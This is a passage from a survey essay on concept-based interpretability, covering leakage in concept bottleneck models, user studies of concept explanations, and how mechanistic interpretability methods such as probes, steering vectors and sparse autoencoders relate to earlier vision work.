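Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anything else is known, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula subtracts the true concept's mutual information with the label from the predicted score's, then divides the difference by H(y). A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

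In the digit example, odd and even are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is always 0, so it gives no information about the label, while the soft score determines the label completely. The leakage score is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. A second score similarly measures how much more information the predicted concepts give about one another than the true concepts do.

Two models from their experiments on pictures of simple 3D shapes show why such a measure is useful. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy, and they differed only in the weight that training had given to the concepts. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, the model with the larger weight performed as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that predictor. The difference between the models was already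 visible in their leakage scores, which can be computed without replacing any concepts.

Across eight sets of models, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes, and was 0.72 on the birds. The leakage score stayed close to zero for hard models. Parisini and colleagues identified four main causes of leakage: too little weight on the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts, scores that can hold more detail than the concept labels, and a label predictor too simple to represent the true rule. Raising the weight on the concepts reduced leakage but never removed it from soft models.

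For the birds, a network can have a leakage score of zero even though it ignores the wings. If it recognises the species and copies that species' row of class-level labels, its "black wings" score reveals exactly as much about the species as the label does. A poor detector can also hide leakage, because the legitimate information it loses offsets the extra information it picks up.

### When the classifier hides bad concepts

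A model's concepts can also be unreliable without any leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied this in post-hoc bottleneck models, which learn concept vectors for a network that is already trained. They judged the concept scores separately from the classifier that had learned to use them.

The study used pictures of single geometric objects, such as a red striped square, so the true concepts in each picture were known exactly. It compared two final classifiers for each model. One was the usual kind, which is trained on the model's own concept scores and can learn to compensate for errors in them. The other applied the correct rule for deriving the 36 classes from the true concepts, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named for.

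| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy (%) | Learned classifier (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show whether the concepts were right. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which gives 2.8%. The detector often missed concepts that were present. A model that mostly predicts "absent" can still have fairly high concept accuracy, but it rarely gets all of an object's concepts right.

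In the second row, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned concept vectors from one collection of pictures and used them on another, a shortcut that TCAV's users also often take. A vector for "striped" learned from abstract patterns may point in the wrong direction for striped squares. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to predict this problem without concept labels for the new pictures. They trained a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two collections. The more easily it did so, the worse the concept vectors transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

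The third row may seem surprising, since a quarter of the labels were wrong. Random errors do little harm because they point in no consistent direction and average out. Errors are harmful if they depend on what is in the picture, for example if the labelling model reports a boat wherever there is water. In symbols, the concept vectors come out right if

E[(c̃(x) − c(x)) · aⱼ(x)] = 0

for every activation aⱼ, where c̃ is the label from the vision-language model, c is the true value and E is the average over pictures. In the boat example, some activations respond to water, the errors rise and fall with them, and the average isn't zero.

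Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest using the size of this correlation to choose between labelling models, but this would have worked poorly on their own data. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP, yet the model trained on its labels did far worse under the correct rule. Differences in how the two models were trained may explain part of the gap. The pictures also showed plain shapes on a white background, and vision-language models probably label ordinary photographs better. The comparison of the two classifiers is more useful, and it can be repeated on any dataset with reliable concept labels and a known rule.

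### Hard answers and what they cost

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts carry no information about the label. A soft model was still highly accurate, while yes-or-no answers reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

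Hard answers often reduce accuracy on real tasks too. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) recounts two ways to recover the lost accuracy, which Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022. The first was to predict the concepts in sequence, each taking the earlier ones into account, so that when a user corrects one concept, the model can update related ones. The second was to add a separate side channel that carries information the concepts miss. This keeps the extra information out of the named scores, but users can't read it, and their corrections have less effect when the final prediction depends partly on the side channel.

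*CBM-Bench* compared three hard models, including the sequential design of Havasi and colleagues, with three soft ones in November 2026. Besides leakage, Alshami and colleagues measured purity. For each true concept, they found the unit that matches it best and the unit that matches it second best, and took the difference between the two matches. A large difference means that only one unit tracks the concept. The accuracies and shares of evidence in the table are percentages:

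| | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, birds | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| Task accuracy, PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |
| Task accuracy, Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
| Evidence inside the marked region, birds | 34–38 | 26–40 | – |
| Evidence inside the marked region, PartImageNet | 14–16 | 11–17 | – |
| Evidence inside the marked region, Pascal-Part | 6–7 | 6–7 | – |
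| Leakage | Almost none | Higher | – |
| Purity | Higher | Lower | – |

The hard models leaked less and had purer concepts, but their evidence was no more likely to come from the right part of the picture. Restricting a unit to a yes-or-no answer limits how much information it can pass on but doesn't affect which part of the picture it responds to. Remedies for leakage can therefore leave the 2009 problem unsolved, and a study that reports only leakage omits whether the units respond to the right part of the picture, which users also need to know.

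Alshami and colleagues also set the most influential concepts to zero one after another and recorded how accuracy fell. They measured the area under each accuracy curve, which is larger when accuracy falls less. On the bird data, the area was 0.07 to 0.11 for five of the models and 0.47 for the concept embedding model, which passes on a whole vector for each concept. This model spreads its evidence for a species over so many concepts that the few ranked highest in an explanation account for little of the decision.

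When researchers discover units first and name them afterwards, as Rao and colleagues did with a sparse autoencoder, there are no true labels to compare the units with. Alshami and colleagues instead took the 15 pictures that activated each unit most and checked whether the regions responsible fell into separate visual groups. A unit that responds to both wheels and faces would produce two groups. Autoencoders that learn nested sets of directions, from general to specific, had the fewest units with more than one group. An earlier score, based on verbal descriptions of the regions, had placed the same autoencoders among the worst. In a user study, both scores agreed with people's judgements to some extent, and the visual score apparently agreed more closely. A unit with a single visual group can still have the wrong name.

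### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, opposes eliminating leakage, arguing that concept lists are almost never complete and that a strict bottleneck then makes a model useless. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", for example, the model may be unable to recognise reptiles. In the extreme case of PartImageNet, nobody would choose a model with purer concepts but 10% accuracy over one with 75% accuracy.

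On this view, leakage is benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training a model to predict the label well when all its concepts are set to their true values, while letting it carry other useful information. The paper reports that such models stay accurate and still respond to corrections. It also points out that critics often call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the word, so no experiment could prove them wrong.

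The argument is convincing for corrections but weaker for a person who only reads the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. That seems wrong for a hard model with no side channel, because its answer follows entirely from the listed concepts. Such a model lacks accuracy, but its users can measure that. With a leaky model, they can't tell from the scores how much of the answer came from something other than the listed concepts.

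Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so training may encode information about spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes that information. The recommendation may be more accurate on average than that of a strict model, whose scores encode only the named concepts, but the doctor can't tell what the correction did.

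Developers can also use leakage to improve the concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing soft scores with yes-or-no values on the same task. If the soft scores do much better, the list probably lacks something relevant, and experts can look for the missing concept or split an existing one into more precise concepts.

The names of TCAV's vectors and network dissection's units are open to the same doubt as the names of a bottleneck model's concepts, so that doubt is not a reason to return to post-hoc explanation. A bottleneck model at least computes its answer from its concept scores, so a developer can change a score and see whether the answer changes.

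### A test for a single model

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports two checks, run on several designs, that need no new pictures. The researchers first trained each model on shuffled concept labels, which no longer matched the pictures. A model that depends on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. Two hard designs stayed at or near that level, but a label-free model, which learns its units from CLIP's scores, was almost as accurate as it was without shuffling. The researchers then took models trained on the correct labels and replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values. Accuracy rose for the other designs and fell sharply for the label-free one. Part of that fall may have come from replacing graded similarity scores with values its classifier hadn't been trained on.

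These checks can reveal that a model ignores the meaning of its concepts, but a model that recognises crows by their heads could pass both. Settling the matter for one concept in one model takes pictures in which that concept varies independently of everything that usually comes with it. For "wheel", a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of metal objects with wheels, metal objects without wheels, wooden objects with wheels and wooden objects without wheels. The score should depend on the wheels in both materials and hardly change with the material. In pictures that show a wheel, covering it should lower the score, and covering an equally large area elsewhere shouldn't.
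2. Exchange the wheel scores of pictures that agree about wheels, for example a car and a carriage that both have them. The predicted classes should stay the same. In the digit example, exchanging the scores of the 1 and the 0 would reverse both answers and expose the leak.
3. Change the wheel score from "yes" to "no" and leave the other concepts alone. The prediction should change in the cases where an expert who learned that the object had no wheels would also give a different answer, and stay the same in the others.

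## Whether named concepts help people correct or predict a model

Even a "wheel" detector that passes all these tests is useful only if people can use its score, for example by correcting it when it is wrong or by predicting from it what the model will do next. Few studies have tested either with real people.

### Twenty questions about a bird

In one of the earliest examples, from 2010, Steve Branson, Catherine Wah and colleagues combined a vision program with a user's answers to questions about a photographed bird. In *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, Hays compares the method to twenty questions. The user only needs to see features such as whether the belly is yellow, and doesn't need to know any species.

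The system starts with the vision program's probability for each species *c*, given the photograph *x*, and updates it with the user's answers *U* = u₁, u₂, …:

p(c | x, U) ∝ p(c | x) · p(u₁ | c) · p(u₂ | c) · …

Here p(u | c) is how often people give the answer *u* for that species, including by mistake. The system then asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, so it picks the question with the largest value of

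H(c | x, U) − Σᵤ p(u | x, U) · H(c | x, U, u)

Suppose four species are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits, and two of them have yellow bellies. Asking about the belly would remove 1 bit if people always answered correctly, but it removes only 0.28 bits if they are right 80% of the time. A question that singles out one of the four species removes 0.56 bits if people answer it correctly 95% of the time, so the system would ask that one first. A mistaken "yes" to the yellow belly also doesn't rule out the correct species, because the two species without one still have a probability of 0.1 each.

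The test used 6,033 photographs of 200 species and 25 questions covering 288 attributes. Crowd workers answered the questions and rated their confidence. The vision program alone identified 19% of the birds, the answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. The program added little accuracy, but it reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43 when users could stop as soon as the system showed them the right species. Hays points out that these results assume users always recognise the right species when they see it.

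Branson, Perona and colleagues later built a bird field guide on the same principle, which they described as combining "ignorant humans with poor-sighted machines".

### Simulated and human corrections

A concept bottleneck model replaces its predicted value for a concept with the user's answer, without adjusting for how often people get that concept wrong. Most tests since 2020 have also not involved users. Like the tests by Koh and colleagues, they had a program enter the dataset's own labels.

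This overstates what a person can do. The program is never wrong by the dataset's standard, never changes a value that was already right, and never becomes less accurate through boredom. In the bird dataset, the concept labels are set for each species rather than each picture, so its corrections also give the model information about the species. Some simulations give the expert a fixed error rate, but they usually spread the errors at random. People probably make most of their mistakes on the same blurred or unusual pictures that the model gets wrong.

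Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people make the corrections themselves. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each classified ten pictures as showing a melanoma or a harmless growth. A bottleneck model suggested a diagnosis and showed its scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", which the participants could change with sliders. The model's suggestions were right for 70% of these pictures.

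Seven of the twelve participants used the sliders, making 93 changes to the concept scores. The scores mostly stayed as accurate or improved, but the model's diagnoses generally didn't improve, and only 14 changes altered a diagnosis. Participants who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the others. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, and it had no comparison group working without the model.

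Furby and colleagues counted 45 of the 93 changes as "feature adjustments" rather than corrections. In these, participants moved a slider part of the way or changed the same concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would react. A simulation leaves out this use of the sliders, which may be how people learn what a model responds to.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues divided the players into eight groups of 13, which differed in how accurate the model was and what it showed. Showing the concepts raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the less accurate one (p = 0.042 for the two combined, in a one-tailed test). Being able to change concepts had no statistically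 significant effect, and 23 of the 52 players who could change them did so. These 23 agreed with the model more often afterwards but didn't make clearly better moves, which Furby and colleagues interpret as a sign of misplaced trust.

They also cite a more successful case, a document recommender that lets readers edit the concepts it has inferred about their interests. These edits improved its recommendations by 20% to 47%. Readers know their own interests best, whereas a dermatologist looking at a photograph may be no more certain than the model about whether it shows a plaque.

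### How many concepts people can use

People can predict a model from its concepts only if they recognise those concepts. Kim and colleagues had shown that people misread saliency maps, but hadn't tested whether they do better with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this with 125 crowd workers.

Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see in each one. The interface added up the weights of those concepts to score each of four classes, and the researchers counted the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction of the model's answer. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each class.

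| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked (%) | Model's answer predicted (%) | Median time per photograph (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Guessing would give 25%. The advantage of concepts over example pictures is small compared with the spread in participants' scores, which had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

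Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation produced the model's answer from the dataset's concept labels. A simulated user who entered those labels would therefore have scored 100%, but real users scored about 64%.

The study's limit of 32 concepts per explanation, far below the 112 in the usual bird model, mainly reflects how many people are willing to use. When participants could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, and saw how often each explanation matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Their ability to recognise the concepts already declined when the number rose from 8 to 16.

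### The pictures behind an explanation

Even a person who marks every concept correctly depends on the explanation being right. Post-hoc methods need a "probe dataset" of pictures with concept labels to test the network on. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene network with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The most important concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

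Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. One unit was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. For TCAV, the two datasets' vectors for each of 32 concepts had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, although both sets of vectors were good at recognising their concepts in their own dataset. A user who received only one of these explanations could not tell how much of it came from the choice of pictures.

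Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks could be using some of these concepts. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a standard network's features, then compared how well these worked with how well the scene network recognised its classes. They measured both with normalised average precision, which corrects for some things being more common than others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it scored between 9.6% ("screen door") and 39.9% ("toilet"). The network probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding the toilet if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

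This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof. A network may detect toilets in a middle layer but not represent them clearly in the late features that the classifiers used. The scene network had also learned from far more pictures than the concept classifiers had.

### Advice on emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of bottleneck models as advisers. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each model had only six concepts. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right, and the model was right on eight of the ten.

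The researchers assigned people to four conditions, which differed in what the model showed them. The table gives the share of correct answers in percent:

| Task | No help | Predicted label | Label and concepts | Label and concepts that people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly over no help on the emails, but only the two with concepts did on the sparrows. Neither of those two was significantly better overall than the label alone in either study, and that comparison isolates the effect of the concepts. When the model was wrong about an email, however, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

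People changed concepts more often when the model had them wrong. On the emails they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, and on the sparrows 33% and 5%. Had all these changes been final, they would have made the email concepts more accurate only if the model had more than 29% of them wrong, and the sparrow concepts only if it had more than 13% wrong. This may help explain why changing concepts went with better answers on the sparrows (88% correct, compared with 79% when people changed nothing) but not on the emails. However, people could undo their changes, and a disagreement about "time pressure" isn't always a mistake.

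About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows in that condition to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who choose to change concepts may also look more carefully at the birds. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole effect, since excluding people who never changed a concept made no such difference on the emails.

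The data from the no-help condition for the sparrows are also less reliable than those from the other conditions. The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those failures were in the no-help condition. They assigned the first 400 recruits at random, but assigned the last 151 to conditions that were short of people. The results were the same for the first 400 alone.

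Conditions otherwise favoured concepts, since the researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. People who changed concepts also rated the model as less able to outperform a novice. This may be a sensible adjustment, since the model was wrong on a fifth of the items.

### Predicting a self-driving car

A person in a self-driving car mainly needs to know what it will do next. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) introduced CW-Net to help with this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which *Nature* published in September 2026. CW-Net adds a concept layer to the planner, the network that chooses the car's path, and the last part of the planner bases its decisions on those concepts. A display shows the active concepts, such as "close to cyclist". According to MIT News' *System helps humans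 predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the layer on 130 million labelled scenes and made it imitate the original planner's decisions.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes tests in a real car with a safety driver at the wheel. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, as the driver expected, but a backup system had done the braking. The display showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account, and the driver was more cautious around the cyclist after noticing this.

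In the first case the concept misdescribed the road but accurately described the planner, which was what the driver needed to know. Predicting a model can therefore be easier than correcting it, because the person doesn't have to supply a better value. These cases show how a display can overturn a wrong guess, but not how often it would do so in ordinary driving. Tomov, a senior author of the study who works for the car's developer, Motional, also notes that the planner was an early version with known gaps. A more reliable planner would make fewer errors for the display to reveal.

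The researchers also ran larger online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, though "significantly" doesn't indicate how large the improvement was. Predicting a car's behaviour from a recording is also easier than taking over from the car in time. The explanations may not be fully faithful either, because the decision passes through the concept scores, but a score named "approaching stopped vehicle" can also carry other information.

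### Concepts against a confidence score

Participants in the study by Bogani and colleagues did not see how confident the model was. A confidence score is easy to display, takes a second to read, and serves the same purpose as the concepts, helping users decide when to overrule the model. If the two wrong predictions in ten usually have low confidence, a user can concentrate on the low-confidence predictions without looking at any concepts.

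An experiment to decide between them would use one bottleneck model and show the same predictions to five groups, with people assigned at random:

1. The predicted label.
2. The label and a calibrated confidence score, meaning that predictions with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time.
3. The label, the score and the concepts.
4. The same, with concepts that people can change.
5. The same as the third group, but with concept values taken from other cases that have the same predicted label.

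The fifth group would show whether people benefit from the information the concepts give about the case, or only from spending longer on it. Participants should do the task for a living, and the right answers should come from a source other than the concept labels, such as a biopsy for skin lesions. The analysis should include everyone who could change the concepts, whether or not they did, and report time taken and accuracy separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong.

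The groups would have to be larger than before. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 79% and 83%, the experiment would need about 1,500 judgements per group, or 150 people judging ten cases each, and more than that because judgements by the same person tend to be alike. Bogani and colleagues had about 90 people per condition. To test prediction instead of correction, the same groups could say what the model will do on new cases. For a car, the plain alternative would be a display that shows only the probability of braking. Concepts would be worth showing if the third or fourth group did better than both the second and the fifth in a similar amount of time.

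## Whether language-model interpretability continues this work or rediscovers it

Since about 2021, much of the research on explaining neural networks has focused on language models. In this work, often called "mechanistic interpretability", researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. Like those who worked on images earlier, they look for human concepts in activations, and they have met many of the same problems. Critics accuse them of rediscovering known ideas under new names, while defenders reply that the most important tools and results are new.

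### The case for rediscovery

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that AI safety researchers had renamed existing ideas. They call a unit "polysemantic" if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They say a layer shows "superposition" if the directions for its concepts aren't all at right angles, so activity for one concept partly registers as another. Casper pointed out that other researchers had studied very similar problems since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Losch and colleagues' semantic bottleneck, the concept layer for street scenes, was another early attempt to give each unit a single meaning.

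Casper's main example was the softmax linear unit, a 2022 design from the AI company Anthropic that makes the units of a layer compete to be active. On the podcast AXRP, Casper explained that this is a form of lateral inhibition, which earlier researchers knew reduced entanglement. They had also developed several other remedies. Someone who read only the safety literature might think the new design was the main option and never try the others.

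*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how this separation came about. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. Most interpretability research in vision at the time produced saliency maps, and Olah wanted a separate name for the study of a network's internal circuits. In 2021 his group turned to language models, where other researchers had been doing similar work since about 2016. They had trained probes, named individual neurons and changed activations to see what happened, and had run a popular workshop since 2018.

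Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs and forums and at invitation-only workshops. The reading lists in popular guides to the field started with work from 2021 or 2022. One guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Old debates about probes also came back. By 2019 language researchers knew that a badly designed probe could appear to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders inherit many criticisms of probes, including the lack of evidence that the model uses what they find. But their complaint is mainly about neglected research on language, so it doesn't show that the newcomers overlooked work on visual concepts. Olah's group had started in vision research.

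### The case for novelty

Some discoveries in language-model interpretability have no counterpart in the earlier concept research, whose methods could show that a network used stripes but not the steps by which it did so. One example is induction heads, which can help a language model predict "B" after "A B A B A". These are attention heads, components that look up earlier parts of the text. Some search for a previous "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. Language researchers had already described single heads, but the work on induction heads explained how pairs of them interact.

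Superposition is also a more specific idea than entanglement. Bau and colleagues could separate the mixed concepts in a rotated layer by reversing the rotation. No rotation can do this if a layer holds more concepts than it has units.

Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. If only "dog" is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along the dog direction and −0.5 along the other two. A detector that ignores negative values gets all three concepts right. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and both units output zero. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

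*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that this idea led researchers to sparse autoencoders. Unlike factorisation, an older way to split activations into parts, a sparse autoencoder can find more directions than a layer has units. It also needs no list of concepts in advance. In one case, a single direction classified sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English more accurately than the test dataset's official labels.

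Causal tests have become more precise too. A researcher can run a model on "the capital of France is", copy in activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Setting a unit to zero, as Bau and colleagues did, is a cruder test. But many researchers don't use the more precise tests. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic research now rarely refers to causality, and Sharkey and colleagues regret that researchers in the field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

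Renaming may also do less harm than Casper suggested. Some readers replied that reframing an old problem is valuable in itself. On AXRP, Casper supported this view by noting that Turing machines and the lambda calculus are equivalent descriptions of computation, yet studying both has arguably led to richer insights than studying one. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that one of the original papers on polysemanticity discusses disentanglement, and that the paper on softmax linear units mentions lateral inhibition. Casper accepted this and claimed only that people in the safety community hear more about one another's methods than about equally relevant work elsewhere.

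### Four pairs of methods

How much language-model interpretability repeats earlier work depends on the method. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations to strengthen a concept in its output. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) and *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) study steering vectors in language models but don't cite TCAV, although TCAV's vectors come from the same kind of data. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) cites TCAV and calls all such directions concept activation vectors.

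The links are clearer for the other methods. Sharkey and colleagues count network dissection as early mechanistic interpretability and describe factorisation as a forerunner of sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses network dissection's list of concepts to name the units of a sparse autoencoder.

| Earlier method | Later method | What is the same | What differs | Does the later work cite the earlier? |
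|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector | Linear probe, steering vector | A direction computed from examples with and without a concept | TCAV measures how a class score changes along the direction, a probe only detects the concept, and a steering vector changes the output | Sometimes |
| Network dissection | Automatic neuron labelling | A program names each unit after what activates it | Dissection chooses from a fixed list, while a language model can write any description, which researchers test by predicting new activations | Yes, in the works above |
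| Clustering or factorising activations | Sparse autoencoder | An algorithm finds groups or directions without labels, and names come later | A sparse autoencoder learns a very large set of directions and uses only a few at a time | Yes, for factorisation |
| Concept bottleneck model | Bottleneck language model | The model computes named scores before its answer | The output can be free text instead of one of a few classes | Yes, as an open adaptation |

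Language researchers were already training probes in 2016, before TCAV, so the first row isn't a simple case of an old idea and a new one. Steering, however, began in vision. In their historical notes, Wu and colleagues trace it to Anders Larsen and colleagues, who in 2016 averaged the activations for images with a visual attribute and subtracted the average for images without it. They used the resulting "attribute vector" to control an image generator, and other vision researchers adopted the technique. Nishant Subramani and colleagues proposed steering vectors for language models in 2022, and mechanistic interpretability researchers took up variations from late 2023. Many of these later vectors are also differences of averages.

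### When a probe and a steering vector coincide

A probe looks for the direction that best separates two groups of activations, while the simplest steering vector runs from the average of one group to the average of the other. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector for examples with the concept and μ₀ the average for those without it, and let d = μ₁ − μ₀. Suppose that the activations vary around both averages in the same way, as described by the covariance matrix Σ. A good separating direction w puts the two averages far apart compared with the variation within each group, so it maximises

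J(w) = (w · d)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (w · d)] d

The expression in square brackets is a single number, which affects only the length of w. The best separator therefore points along

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

If all units vary equally and independently, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, σ²I. Then w points along d, so the probe and the steering vector point in the same direction.

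The difference of averages and the best separator can point in different directions when units are correlated. Suppose a layer has two units, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that the concept raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.5. The difference of averages is (1, 0.5), but the best separator points along (2, −1). Subtracting the second unit cancels much of the random variation the two units share. The averages are 1.12 standard deviations apart along the separator, compared with 0.87 along the difference. But adding the separator to the activations would lower the second unit, which the concept raises.

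This could also distort the results of TCAV, which gets its concept vector from a classifier. Suppose a class score rises by 0.2 when the first unit's activation rises by 1, and by 1 when the second unit's does. Moving along (1, 0.5), the average change that comes with the concept, raises the score by 0.7, but moving along (2, −1), the TCAV vector, lowers it by 0.6. A TCAV user would conclude that the concept counts against the class, although the average change favours it.

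Researchers on concept explanation have proposed a replacement called PatCAV, which divides the covariance between the activations and the concept labels by the variance of the labels. If a share p of the examples has the concept, this is

p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) / [p(1 − p)] = μ₁ − μ₀

PatCAV is exactly the difference between the average of the examples with the concept and the average of those without it. FastCAV, another method from the concept-based literature, subtracts the average of all examples from the average of those with the concept. When the two groups are the same size, the result is half the PatCAV difference, so it has the same direction. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out these equivalences, and the three methods get identical results in their tests. For these methods, the charge of rediscovery is well supported in both directions.

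### Steering against a simple request

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare how well such methods detect a concept in text and make a language model write about it. For each test, they took 500 concepts, such as "error messages related to system calls", from lists of named directions in sparse autoencoders. They tested two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

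For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and ordinary responses from Gemma served as examples without it. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The detection test also had harder examples that used a related word in a different sense. The steering test added each method's vector to Gemma's activations while the model followed ten everyday instructions. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

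The table shows averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
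| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any change to its activations. The difference of averages beat the sparse autoencoders at both tasks, though only modestly at steering, where it won about 59% of the comparisons. It detected concepts about as well as the linear probe but steered much better. This would be expected if the probe had learned to cancel shared variation, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

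Much of the sparse autoencoders' weakness at detection came from the names of their directions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best direction for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They note that the automatic names often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing directions this way didn't improve steering, so the names can't explain the autoencoders' weakness there. The comparison also used only concepts known in advance, so it didn't measure how well sparse autoencoders find unlisted ones.

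A classifier that only counts words scored almost as well as the best methods on the detection test, even though it can't recognise an abstract concept in unfamiliar wording. This raises doubts about the test. Wu and colleagues say that the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. The other methods' high scores may depend partly on the same biases, much as the early "wheel" detector depended on metal.

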